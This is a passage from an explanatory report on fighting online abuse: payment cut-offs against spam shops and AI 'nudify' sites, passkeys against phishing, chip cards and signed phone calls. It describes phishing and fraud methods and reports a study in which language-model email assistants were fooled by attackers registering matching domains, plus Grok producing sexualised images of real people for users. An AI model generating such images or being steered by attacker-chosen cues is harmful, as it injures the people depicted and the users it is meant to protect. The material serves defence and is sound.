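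Software sellers did much worse. The 38% is based on only six accounts, but the sellers' own messages support it. In November 2011 a large software company began complaining about every programme that sold its products and every new account those programmes opened. One programme, OEMPay, told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it would close while it looked for another. A forum member wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for pirated software. A week later the same member reported that every such programme had closed, but two had kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products, which left it with no grounds for complaint.

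The pharmacies were richer and faced less systematic pressure, but they suffered too. One advertiser wrote in March 2012 that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Some programmes tried to screen out test purchases by telephoning new customers or asking for a scan of an identity card or a prescription. Real customers disliked these checks, and an advertiser for one of these programmes complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Other programmes disguised what their payments were for. In 2010 nearly 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code, but by the last two months of the study about 70% were labelled as cosmetics, groceries or something else. A software seller ran its payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. Banks close such accounts as soon as they learn of them, whoever complains, so these arrangements were more fragile than the ones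 they replaced. Several programmes tried PayPal, Western Union or Bitcoin, but McCoy and colleagues saw little sign that customers switched to them.

The study has two weaknesses. Some shops may have recognised the researchers and refused their orders, which would have looked like a payment problem. More importantly, McCoy and colleagues tracked accounts and orders rather than spam, so they could not tell how much less spam people received.

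### The hosting company that went dark

An earlier action against spammers' suppliers reduced spam, but only briefly. In November 2008, two internet carriers disconnected McColo, a hosting company in California, after inquiries from *The Washington Post*. Several of the largest botnets were controlled from servers at McColo, and worldwide spam fell by more than half almost at once. By the following spring, it had returned to roughly its old level.

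Disconnecting McColo took the botnets' control servers offline, but the hijacked computers remained infected and the shops could still take payments. The operators therefore had the computers and the income to start again. Rustock, one of the botnets run from McColo, was still active in 2010, when Levchenko and colleagues collected over 140 million links from it.

Cutting off a service that is hard to replace seems to work best when someone is willing to do it repeatedly. The software company pursued every new account, whereas the carriers acted against McColo only once. The pharmacies, which faced patchier complaints, also recovered, even though they lost their banks. These cases therefore don't establish that banks are the right target and hosting companies the wrong one.

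Cutting off payments has also worked against abuse other than spam. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, studied services that charge to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Park found that undermining their payment system could limit their activity and make accepting payments riskier. Google (2015) listed disrupted payments to illegal pharmacies and counterfeit software sellers among the successes of its academic partners. Google wanted to escape a "reactive defense cycle" by targeting the suppliers and finances of abuse, and reported that studying the supply chain had helped it raise the black-market price of fake accounts by 30% to 40%.

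### Services that undress photographs

"Nudify" services use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude image, usually without that person's consent. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 of these websites in July 2024, 19 of which specialised in images of women. An image cost an average of 31 cents on the cheapest paid plans. The researchers looked for the sites' suppliers, hoping to find a weak point, and cited *Click Trajectories* as their model.

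As businesses, these services look a lot like the spam pharmacies. Eight of the 20 paid other people to bring in customers, and the six that published their terms offered 25% to 50% of the revenue. One service in a later survey, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), claimed to have paid its promoters over $2.6 million at rates of up to 40%, which would imply at least $6.5 million in sales through them. The survey covered 181 websites that together averaged 40 million visitors a month. Some were general image editors that lack safeguards, so not every visitor came for fake nudes.

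The sites depend on a few well-known technology companies. *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, an audit by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery for 62 of 85 sites. Customers could log in to 53 of them with a Google account. In the institute's larger sample, Cloudflare alone served 58% of the sites. The institute found no sign that such suppliers knew what they were supporting.

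If Cloudflare withdrew, many sites would go down at once, but the institute warns that operators can quickly set them up elsewhere because they run on standard software. Many operators also keep spare sites. Among 28 sites that it examined closely, the institute found at least 12 groups under common control, based on shared icons, addresses and contact details. Hosting therefore looks as replaceable for these services as it was for spammers.

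### Card payments that end in cryptocurrency

Many nudify services can take payment without a merchant account, so cutting off payments may work less well against them than it did against spammers. Seventeen of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied accepted cryptocurrency, and five accepted nothing else. Four offered discounts of 10% to 20% for paying with cryptocurrency.

Bitcoin did little to help the pharmacies in 2012 because most customers wanted to pay by card. On some nudify sites, customers can now choose "pay by card" and see a familiar checkout page, but the payment goes through an intermediary and reaches the site as cryptocurrency. The customer's bank may not know what the money was for, and the site has no bank that could close its account or keep 10% of its revenue.

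Nudify sites have other ways to take payment. At least four of the 28 sites took Telegram Stars, a currency that users of the messaging app can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. One site with over a million visitors a month recruited people to receive customers' money through their own Venmo, Cash App or Zelle accounts and pass it on. It advertised that they could earn $1,000 to $5,000 a month. Sellers also use ordinary marketplaces. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on Fiverr, a site for hiring freelancers. About 83% of the offers included features that could produce deepfakes, and three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025.

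Such detours suggest that these businesses struggle to keep ordinary card processing, much as the pharmacies did. The detours also create new places to intervene, since Apple and Google could pressure Telegram over what people buy with its currency, and card networks could pressure the intermediaries that sell the cryptocurrency. Whether those intermediaries are a bottleneck depends on how many there are and how quickly a site can switch between them. Finding out would require test purchases on the scale of the spam studies.

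### What companies and governments have done

In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay, asking them to find and remove sellers of deepfake nudes. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes the letter in a review of how companies and legislators have responded to this abuse. In 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found PayPal mentioned on 20 sites and Visa's branding on 19. It did not check whether those payments worked, so some logos may have been there only to reassure customers.

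App stores have been more effective, at least within their own stores. In early 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could undress people in photographs. Both companies removed dozens of them. Indicator separately reported that 43 face-swapping apps it had flagged were removed. In March 2026 the institute could still find nudify apps with obvious search terms, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. App stores can do this because they control both the listing and the download, though a determined customer can still use a website.

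Advertising has been harder to control. Meta sued a company behind a network of nudify services and announced new enforcement measures, according to Indicator's *Exposing nudifier and undress apps*. Yet Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) counted at least 9,156 further advertisements on Facebook and Instagram between September 10 and early December 2025. Even a complete ban might not reduce existing demand much. Display advertisements brought only 2.7% of visits to the ten busiest sites in the institute's survey, while more than half came from people who went directly to the site.

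The clearest closure is that of MrDeepFakes, a site for sharing and commissioning fake pornography that had over 650,000 users. Its closure resembles McColo's: it shut down in May 2025 after a supplier withdrew its service and the site lost data. Many of its early members had come from Reddit, which banned its main deepfake forum in 2018. Similarly, after Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, banned models of real people in 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of them to another site, Hugging Face.

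Overall, the trade did not shrink in 2025. Indicator found that ten leading nudify sites had over 10 million visits in October, 4% more than six months earlier. The figure might have been higher without these measures, but there is no sign of a collapse like the one among software sellers in 2011.

A company with a lawful business to protect can respond differently. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to produce thousands of sexualised images of women and children. X first limited image requests to paying customers, but according to Ding and colleagues, free users could still make the images through Grok's own website and app. The developer, xAI, then added safeguards. In March 2026, people posted about 15,000 requests to alter pictures of women, but Grok appeared to have stopped complying. Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its app store,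 but public outcry and government investigations make it hard to say how much that threat contributed.

### Laws aimed mostly at the pictures

Most of the laws concern people who make or share the images, rather than the businesses that sell them. The federal Take It Down Act bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and since May 2026 has required platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. It does not require payment companies or hosts to drop a nudify service. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws and found that only five explicitly covered technology companies. Minnesota went further in May 2026 with a law that forbids anyone who controls a website or app from letting people use it to nudify images.

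Enforcement is difficult when the operators are abroad or hidden. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 sites in August 2024, and the total had reached 22 by February 2026 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). One of the busiest services in the institute's survey had companies registered in England and Belize, and its terms of service were subject to Estonian law. Since July 2025 Britain has required pornographic sites to verify their visitors' ages, but only two of the 163 nudify sites accessible from Britain did so.

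Suppliers within a court's reach are therefore more attractive targets than the operators. But someone has to identify the accounts and keep reporting new ones. The software company had a trademark, money for test purchases and a commercial reason to continue, all of which a woman usually lacks when a classmate or former partner has made a fake nude from her photograph. Gibson and colleagues considered it unethical to give real people's images to such sites, so they did not upload anyone's picture or buy a subscription. A regulator or card network would be better placed to trace the accounts, and the attorneys general asked the payment companies to do this.

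### Abuse that nobody pays for

Payment cut-offs can only work against abuse that sells something. A phisher who steals a password needs no merchant account, and neither does someone who makes fake nudes for free. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied people who make and request such images on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Requesters post a photograph and ask others to undress the person in it. The makers often use open-weight models, which run without any paid service. The paper found that skilled makers earned admiration and the nickname "wizard", and that many requesters wanted to humiliate an acquaintance. Closing the commercial sites would put the images out of reach for many people without technical skill, but it would not affect these free exchanges.

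### Private companies as judges

The most important objection to payment cut-offs is that they work without a court. A brand owner complains to a card network, the network threatens the bank with a fine, and the bank closes the account. The seller may lose months of withheld revenue before any judge considers the case. Levchenko and colleagues acknowledged that some of the goods might be legal in the countries where the banks were based, and that their proposal would be politically contentious.

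Payment companies can also cut off lawful businesses. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American diplomatic cables, although no court had convicted the organisation of a crime. In July 2025 the online games shop itch.io removed all its adult games from its search results because payment companies had objected to some of them. Two networks carry most card payments in Western countries. This concentration makes payments a good place to stop abuse, but it also makes mistakes unusually harmful, because a business that loses both networks has few alternatives.

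Gibson and colleagues want any action to spare lawful sexual expression, and suggest identifying abusive sites by phrases such as "AI undressing" and by how they advertise. A payment company that did this automatically would be running a classifier, which would produce false positives. These can close a business, whereas a spam filter's false positive hides one message. A hearing before each closure would prevent some of these mistakes, but would also give sellers time to open another account. A compromise would be to stop payments immediately and freeze the withheld money, rather than confiscate it, until someone independent of the bank and the complainant had heard an appeal.

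## Phishing-resistant login: security keys and passkeys

Closing bank accounts doesn't stop a phisher who only wants a password. Security keys and passkeys are designed on the assumption that some people will end up on a fake login page, and they leave the phisher with nothing useful when that happens. A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer. A passkey does the same job with a secret stored on the user's phone or laptop.

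### How a fake page steals a code

The North Bank customer from the earlier example receives an email from northbank-alerts.example. The bank's real site is northbank.example, but the email passes DMARC because the phisher owns the domain it came from. She follows the link to a copy of the bank's login page and types her password, which is sent to the phisher.

One-time codes are meant to make a stolen password useless. After entering her password, the customer types in a short code that the bank texts her or an app on her phone generates. But a fake page can ask for the code too. Google's *New research* (2019) shows a page that checks in real time whether the password works and then asks for the text code. App codes usually change every 30 to 60 seconds, which gives a phisher enough time to log in to the bank's real site if he uses the password and code immediately.

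The code works for anyone who enters it before it expires, and the app that generates it can't check which site the customer is looking at.

### What the key signs

Google engineers helped to design a login that makes this check. In their account of it, Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, in *Security Keys*, assume that most users will fall for a good imitation of their bank's site. The customer first registers her key with the real bank. The key creates a pair of cryptographic keys for northbank.example, keeps the private one and gives the bank the public one. From then on, a login goes like this:

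1. The bank sends her browser a random number, called a challenge, and a label for the key pair it has on file.
2. The browser passes these to the security key, along with the address of the site that is asking.
3. The security key checks whether the label belongs to that address, and refuses if it doesn't.
4. If the address is right, the customer touches the key, which signs the challenge and the address with the private key.
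5. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

Now suppose she is on northbank-alerts.example. The phisher can fetch a genuine challenge from the bank and pass it on to her, but her browser reports the fake site's address to the security key. The key has no key pair for that address, so it can't sign. She can't help the phisher by mistake, because she has no number to type or read out over the phone. A signature from an earlier login wouldn't work either, because the bank sends a new challenge each time.

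PiMRef, the email checker that compares a sender's domain with the organisation named in the message, has to identify which organisation the phisher is imitating. A security key avoids this step by comparing the current site's address with the one from registration. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group that standardised security keys and passkeys, quotes a draft from the American standards agency NIST that defines phishing resistance as protection "without reliance on the vigilance of the subscriber".

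With a passkey, the customer unlocks her private key with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN instead of a password. This also protects her from criminals who steal passwords from one site and try them on others. The bank holds only her public key, which nobody can use to log in, and every site has a different one.

### Google's staff and Google's users

Google began requiring security keys for all its employees in early 2017, replacing one-time codes from an app. In July 2018 it told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that it had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since the change. It had more than 85,000 employees, so one key each would have cost about $1.7 million at the retail price of $20. Google did not say how many takeovers it had when it used one-time codes, and any takeover that nobody noticed would not be counted. Still, a company that large and prominent attracts a lot of phishing,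 so luck is unlikely to explain more than a year without a known takeover.

When a login looks suspicious, Google asks for further proof of identity. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) compares several kinds of these checks on ordinary Google accounts, using over 350,000 attempts to get past them in early 2018. Most attempts came from bots, about 51,000 came from phishers who already had the right password, and 453 came from attackers targeting 214 specific accounts.

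| Google asked for | Bots stopped | Phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of last login | 100% (±28) | 10% | too few cases |
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code from an app | 100% | 94% (±7) | too few cases |
| Tap on a prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9) |
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | both of two |

Text codes stopped every bot, because a bot with a list of leaked passwords can't read anyone's messages, but targeted attackers got past them about a quarter of the time. Prompts may do better because they show the user what kind of device is logging in and where it is. Asking for the place of the last login hardly hindered phishers, probably because they had collected that information along with the password.

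The perfect scores for security keys rest on very few cases. The margin of error is 28 points, so keys could block as few as 72% of phishing attacks, and the study can't establish that they do better than prompts. The stronger reason to think they do is that a phisher can trick someone into approving a prompt, but a key won't sign a login for the wrong web address. Google's experience with its own staff fits this explanation.

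The 96% figure for text codes probably overstates how well they work. Doerfler and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the attacker gave up or asked for a different check, and phishers asked for a different check in 38% of cases involving text codes. Phishers also have better tools than they did in 2018. Biometric Update's *FBI warning on Kali365 phishing kit exposes limits of weaker authentication* describes ready-made kits, spread through channels such as Telegram, that let less skilled criminals carry out attacks of this kind.

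Among honest users who had turned on a second login step, 82% of requests for a text code ended in a successful login, compared with 67% of requests for a security key. Nearly everyone who tried to use the key succeeded, so most of the failures came from people who gave up or chose another method, perhaps because they had left the key at home.

### Looking for the fake page instead

A browser or security company can try to recognise the fake page and block it. Unlike changing the login, this protects people who have no passkey and can stop pages that ask for a card number or install malicious software.

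Classifiers can be quite good at detecting phishing sites. Heiding and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 did this with 98% precision and recall, meaning it caught 98% of the fake sites and 98% of the sites it flagged were fake. If the test contained equal numbers of fake and honest sites, GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 2% of the honest ones. But fake pages are much rarer on the open web, and if one page in 10,000 is fake, the same classifier would flag about 200 honest pages for each fake one.

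The attackers' speed is another difficulty. In a campaign that Microsoft (2026) described in September, attackers started using new domains within hours of registering them, and sometimes created several for one target company. They often sent the phishing link to an employee's personal phone, where the company's security software may not detect it.

A phisher can also choose a domain to suit the detector. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 language models as email assistants that decide whether to follow a link. Litvak got the best results by telling them, among other things, to compare the link's domain with the sender's. One such instruction caught 93.7% of phishing emails and wrongly flagged 3.8% of legitimate ones. But when the attacker registered one domain and used it for both the sender and the link, such instructions lost up to half their ability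 to catch phishing, because the models correctly followed them and took the match as a sign that the email was legitimate.

That test included only 73 emails with matching domains, all synthetic, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The reason is clearer. The assistant compared two domains that the attacker had chosen, while a passkey checks the page's address against the one where the customer registered it before the attack, so the attacker can't create a match by buying another domain.

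### Training people to notice

Many companies teach their staff to recognise phishing, often by sending them fake phishing emails. Two large studies published in 2025 found that this training has very little effect. In an eight-month trial at UC San Diego Health with more than 19,500 employees, Ho and colleagues found that trained staff fell for the fake emails only slightly less often than untrained staff.

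The other study, by Rozema and Davis, covered 12,511 employees and compared lectures with interactive exercises. According to Litvak, neither produced a statistically significant fall in clicks. If training had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 45% of the time (p = 0.45). All the measured effects were tiny, and a large benefit would probably have shown up in a study of this size, though the result doesn't prove that training is useless.

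Much better training would still leave a company exposed, because an attacker may need to fool only one employee. If training brought the click rate down to 1% and the attacker wrote to 500 people, the chance of at least one click would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. Not every click leads to a stolen password, but the attacker can try again.

Unlike passkeys, training can help against scams that don't need a fake login page. An employee who has learned to distrust sudden requests may question a false invoice or a caller who claims to be from the IT department.

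### Better lures from AI

Advice to look for odd wording was weak even when criminals wrote the emails themselves. In the trial by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of recipients clicked on fully automated emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In another group, which received AI-written emails that a person had helped with, 56% clicked. Human help made almost no difference, although the trial was too small to detect a slight one. The AI tool searched the web for each person and compiled an accurate profile in 88% of cases. Participants had made this easier by stating their affiliation and field when they signed up. They also expected "targeted marketing emails", so they may have been readier to click than an employee who gets such a message unexpectedly. The researchers estimate that automation can make large phishing campaigns up to 50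 times as profitable.

Other evidence suggests that attackers need little information to personalise a phishing email. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, used public Instagram posts from 200 people and found that about ten posts were enough for a convincing personal email. Readers found the AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails. The researchers did not send any to the 200 people, so the study does not show how many would have clicked.

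A more convincing email brings more people to the fake page, but it doesn't change what a passkey does there. Suppose a phisher sends 1,000 emails and half of the people who click go on to try to log in. The number of accounts the phisher gets then depends on what the real site accepts:

| What the real site accepts | Ordinary emails (12% click) | AI-written emails (54% click) |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords from everyone | 60 accounts | 270 accounts |
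| Passwords from one customer in five, passkeys from the rest | 12 | 54 |
| Only passkeys | 0 | 0 |

This covers only logins through a fake page, but a link can also lead to malicious software. In the middle row, the AI-written emails are still four and a half times as effective as the ordinary ones. AI makes the remaining passwords more dangerous, so a site that offers passkeys but keeps accepting passwords gets only part of the benefit.

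### Attacks that go around the key

Some attacks avoid the fake login page or exploit something the site accepts besides a key or passkey. One is session theft, in which an attacker copies the token that a site gives the browser after login to keep the user logged in. Anyone who has the token can use the account. A fake page can't obtain a token from a passkey login, because that login never succeeds, but malicious software on the user's computer can. Lang and colleagues suggest that a site limit the damage by asking for another touch of the key before an important step, such as a payment of more than $1,000.

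Device-code phishing abuses a feature that lets people sign in on one device by approving the login from another. The attacker persuades the victim to approve the attacker's device on the genuine login page. A passkey does not prevent this because the page's address is correct. A company can switch the feature off for everyone who doesn't need it, which stops the attack without anyone having to recognise it.

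Fallback logins are easier to exploit than passkeys. If a site accepts a password and a text code from customers who can't use their passkey, a phisher can ask for those. Microsoft (2026) wrote that "each account is only as secure as its weakest credential". It also warned that attackers can exploit account recovery by posing as a user who has lost access and asking for new credentials. Help desks are vulnerable to this because their job is to let people back in.

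### Passkeys as bait

Microsoft reported in September 2026 that attackers had been phoning employees since May, claiming to be from their employer's help desk and telling them to update their passkey or other login settings immediately. The attackers then used the employees' accounts to copy files and email, and some of the groups went on to extort the victims.

In most of these attacks, the passkey was only part of the caller's pretext. Microsoft says that getting the victim to enrol a passkey was "often not the actor's true objective", and describes three ways the attackers got in. In one, they apparently used a fake page to relay a login that relied on a weaker second step. In another, they used device-code phishing. In the third, they logged in with credentials from an earlier compromise and approved the login with an app they had probably registered days before. None of these involved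 breaking a passkey, and Microsoft recommends passkeys as one of the remedies.

Enrolment could still become a weakness. If an attacker registers their own passkey on someone else's account, the site will accept it as readily as the owner's. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* describes callers who abused the enrolment process for Microsoft accounts after Microsoft began prompting business users to set up passkeys. Okta, which sells login services, had not directly observed any Microsoft accounts compromised this way. Microsoft advises companies to require a phishing-resistant login before anyone can add a new login method, so that a stolen password is not enough to enrol a key.

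These reports don't show that passkeys have driven attackers to new methods. Two of the three routes worked because the accounts still accepted something weaker than a passkey, so the attackers had little need for new methods. Device-code phishing is better evidence of what attackers might turn to, because it can work even against someone who always logs in with a passkey.

### How many people use them

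The FIDO Alliance (2026) estimates that 5 billion passkeys are in use. Its figures come partly from a survey of 11,000 people in ten countries. Biometric Update's *With passkey sign-in secured, FIDO Alliance looks to frontier of digital credentials* reports the share of accounts with a passkey at the alliance's member companies. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the password manager Dashlane counted actual logins by its users between July 2025 and June 2026.

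| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| People who have set up at least one passkey | 75% |
| People who regularly use passkeys where they can | 49% |
| Accounts with a passkey, among those that could have one | 36% |
| Dashlane users' logins to Google | 28% |
| Dashlane users' logins to PayPal | 18% |
| Dashlane users' logins to Amazon | 17% |
| Dashlane users' logins to eBay | 8% |

The measures cover different groups of people, but the share is lower for measures closer to everyday use. Dashlane's customers care enough about passwords to install a password manager, so the public may use passkeys even less.

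Workplaces are not far ahead. The FIDO Alliance found that 57% of organisations still relied on phishable methods for their employees' main daily login. Even among security professionals, 43% log in to work with a password, according to a Yubico and Okta survey described in *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026). Many customers cannot choose passkeys, because one in four major apps and services, including Netflix and Spotify, had not introduced them by June, according to SC Media's *Website shames companies for not offering passkeys* (2026).

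Adoption is nearly complete where an employer can require it, as at Google. Microsoft says phishing-resistant logins cover 99.6% of users and devices within the company. It is now making passkeys the default for its business customers too, according to *Goodbye SMS or phone calls* (Hale, 2026). Consumer services have been slower to require them. Muncaster names one exception, the Japanese company LY Corporation, which has set a spring 2027 deadline for Yahoo Japan users.

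A shop that removes passwords risks losing customers who can't get in. In a Google experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when the site asked for it. Passkeys that synchronise across several devices reduce this risk, but some people will still lose access to all their devices. Microsoft's new recovery process for business accounts then requires a government identity document and a face scan. This is harder to fool than a security question, but users have to give sensitive personal data to a verification company, and a small shop may not want to ask for that. If the shop emails a recovery link instead, its customers' accounts will be only as safe as their email accounts.

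## Chip cards and signed phone calls

A site that adds passkeys but keeps accepting passwords still leaves phishers a way in. Payment cards and phone calls have had the same problem. Banks put chips on cards that kept their old magnetic stripes, and American phone companies began to sign calls that often crossed networks too old to carry a signature. Card fraud records are good enough to estimate how much of the blocked fraud moved to the remaining routes and how much stopped.

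### Why a copied stripe works

A magnetic stripe holds the card number, the expiry date and a short security code, and every reader gets the same data from it. Criminals copy the stripe with a skimmer, a disguised reader that they attach to a cash machine, ticket machine or fuel pump. They then write the data onto a blank card. A shop's terminal can't tell this card from the original because the two stripes are identical.

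A chip contains a secret key that never leaves it. For each purchase, the terminal sends the chip the amount and a fresh random number. The chip combines these with a running count of its transactions and uses the key to compute a one-time code. The customer's bank computes the code it expects and approves the payment only if the two match. If a thief records the exchange, the code they get applies only to that completed purchase. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* (Hayashi, 2025) reports that this process makes it virtually impossible to copy or reuse the information.

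Someone who steals a card also has its chip, so many countries require a PIN as well. Neither the chip nor the PIN helps when a criminal types a stolen card number into a website. Banks call this card-not-present fraud, or remote fraud, which also includes fraudulent orders by phone and post.

### Making the slower party pay

Chip cards are of little use until shops have terminals that can read them, and a shop gains little from a new terminal while its customers still carry stripe-only cards. The American card networks dealt with this through a liability shift. In 2011 and 2012 they announced that, from October 1, 2015, shops would bear the cost of certain in-person fraud that banks had covered. Suppose a thief buys a $1,000 laptop with a forged card. If the real card has a chip but the shop's terminal can read only stripes, the shop bears the loss. If the shop has upgraded, or the bank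 never issued a chip card, the bank still pays.

Less than 5% of in-person payments by credit and ordinary debit card used chips in 2015, but nearly 90% did by 2022. Later deadlines for some machines gave criminals time. American fuel stations had until October 2020 to accept chips. In Australia, the card networks shifted liability for shop purchases in 2013 and 2014, but cash machines had until the end of 2016. King (2019) explains in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* that criminals kept using forged cards at cash machines, and losses from counterfeits rose before falling sharply in 2017.

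A liability shift can also move losses without reducing them. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* reports that large American banks' share of the losses from fraud on their debit cards fell from 59.8% in 2011 to 28.3% in 2023, while the shops' share rose from 38.3% to 49.9% and the cardholders' from under 2% to 21.8%. Total losses per $10,000 spent more than doubled, from $7.80 to $17.60. Chips were only part of the reason losses moved to shops, because shops usually bear the loss on remote purchases, which grew quickly.

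### British fraud went abroad, then online

Britain made chip and PIN mandatory in 2005. These were the losses on British cards before and after, from Electronic Payments International, PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000*, King and UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026):

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2008 | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £129.7m | £169.8m | £47.6m | £4.7m |
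| Lost or stolen cards | £114.4m | £54.1m | £44.2m | £109.8m |
| Remote purchases | £150.8m | £328.4m | £226.9m | £423.5m |
| Other | £109.9m | £57.6m | £46.7m | £56.9m |
| Total | £504.8m | £609.9m | £365.4m | £594.9m |

Counterfeit losses were higher three years after the change than before it, because British cards still had magnetic stripes and most foreign terminals still read them. American Banker's *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade UK Chip Card Protections* reports that losses from counterfeit British cards used abroad rose from £23.8 million in 2004 to £113.2 million in 2007. Counterfeit losses within Britain fell by about £75 million, but displacement more than cancelled that benefit, as losses abroad rose by about £89 million.

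Counterfeit losses on British cards fell steeply from 2009, which the industry attributed to the spread of chip terminals in other countries, and by 2025 they were 97% below their peak. The cards themselves had hardly changed, but they became safer because criminals had fewer places to use a copied magnetic stripe.

Remote fraud more than doubled between 2004 and 2008, which looks like displacement too. But internet shopping was growing even faster, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. Comparing losses with spending helps to separate the two. Card fraud cost £14 for every £10,000 spent in 2004, £12 in 2008 and £5.70 in 2025. Dividing those figures by type gives roughly:

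| Loss per £10,000 spent on cards | 2004 | 2008 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit, lost, stolen and intercepted cards | £8.80 | £4.60 | £1.10 |
| Remote purchases | £4.20 | £6.50 | £4.10 |

By 2008, the types of fraud that chip and PIN targeted had fallen by £4.20 and remote fraud had risen by £2.30, so a little over half of the reduction had reappeared as remote fraud. By 2025, remote fraud was back to its earlier level, even though people did far more of their shopping online. Over two decades, most of the fraud that chip and PIN blocked seems to have stopped rather than moved to other kinds of card fraud.

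Chips don't explain all of the fall in fraud, because banks were also improving their other defences. From the late 2000s, many online shops sent customers to a page where they entered a password for their bank to check, and the industry credits this with much of the fall in remote fraud after 2008. *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, suggests that part of this apparent fall may have come from shifting losses to customers. When the passwords were introduced, some banks changed their terms to make customers responsible for any purchase that used one, and the official figures left out losses that banks refused to refund.

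Attackers have also learned to get round the newer checks. UK Finance reports that they now trick customers into revealing the one-time codes that approve a purchase. Using this and other remote methods, they stole from 3.2 million cards in 2025, up from 1.4 million in 2016, but the average loss fell from £300 to £132.

In 2025 criminals persuaded British bank customers to transfer £576.4 million to them, nearly as much as was lost to all card fraud. Scams that redirect a payment meant for someone genuine, such as a solicitor, fell from over half of these transfer losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. Banks have made progress against them, and one of their tools is a check that the name on the account matches the name the customer typed. But that check doesn't help when criminals give their real names and lie about what they are selling, such as an investment. Losses of this kind rose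 by 35% in a year to £437 million. The figures don't show that the people behind these scams used to forge cards, so there is little basis for counting the scams as fraud displaced by chips.

### American counterfeiters had less reason to move

Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, give losses for the year of the liability shift and the year after:

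| Type of fraud | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68bn | $2.91bn |
| Counterfeit cards (mostly in person) | $3.05bn | $2.62bn |
| Remote | $3.40bn | $4.57bn |
| Total | $7.07bn | $7.48bn |

Americans also spent more on their cards in 2016, which at 2015 fraud rates would have raised losses from both in-person and remote fraud. Compared with those expected losses, in-person fraud was about $0.9 billion lower and remote fraud about $0.8 billion higher. If chips caused both changes, the shift to remote fraud cancelled about nine-tenths of the benefit in the first year.

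Later evidence makes that unlikely. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration* (Hayashi, 2025) found that remote fraud on debit cards on networks such as Visa and Mastercard rose by $2.60 per $10,000 spent in the two years before the liability shift, and by less than $2 in the two years after. It was already growing, and chips did not obviously speed it up.

One possible reason is that counterfeiting remained easy. On the same networks, counterfeit fraud fell from $9.00 per $10,000 of in-person spending in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, then rose to $9.10 by 2021. Criminals can make a card with a deliberately damaged chip, so that the terminal reads the magnetic stripe instead. Most cards on these networks also need no PIN, and the networks stopped requiring signatures in 2018. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) reports a counterfeit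 rate of $8.00 in 2023. Total in-person fraud on these networks was $14.20 per $10,000, compared with about $1.00 in Australia and $0.70 in Europe.

These American figures cover only debit cards from large banks, and the shift may have been clearer on credit cards. Still, they suggest that a low rate of displacement doesn't always mean a defence is working. British criminals moved because copied stripes stopped working in British shops, while many American criminals could carry on as before.

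### How a carrier signs a call

A caller using internet phone software can often choose the number that appears on the recipient's screen. Businesses do this legitimately, for example to show their main switchboard number on every call. A fraudster can use the same feature to display the bank's phone number printed on the back of someone's card. This is called spoofing, and it works for the same reason as a forged sender address on an email.

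The American remedy is a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the country's phone companies, or carriers, oversees its use. In the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a signed call goes through these steps:

1. The caller's carrier decides how much it knows about the caller.
2. It writes a short record with its own name, the calling number and a grade of A, B or C, and signs the record with a private key.
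3. The record travels with the call through any carriers in between.
4. The recipient's carrier looks up the matching public key and checks the signature. It can then use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

An A means the carrier knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. A carrier gives a B if it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number. A C means it can vouch for neither, as often happens with a call from abroad. To sign calls, a carrier needs a certificate from one of 11 approved organisations, and the certificate expires unless the carrier renews it.

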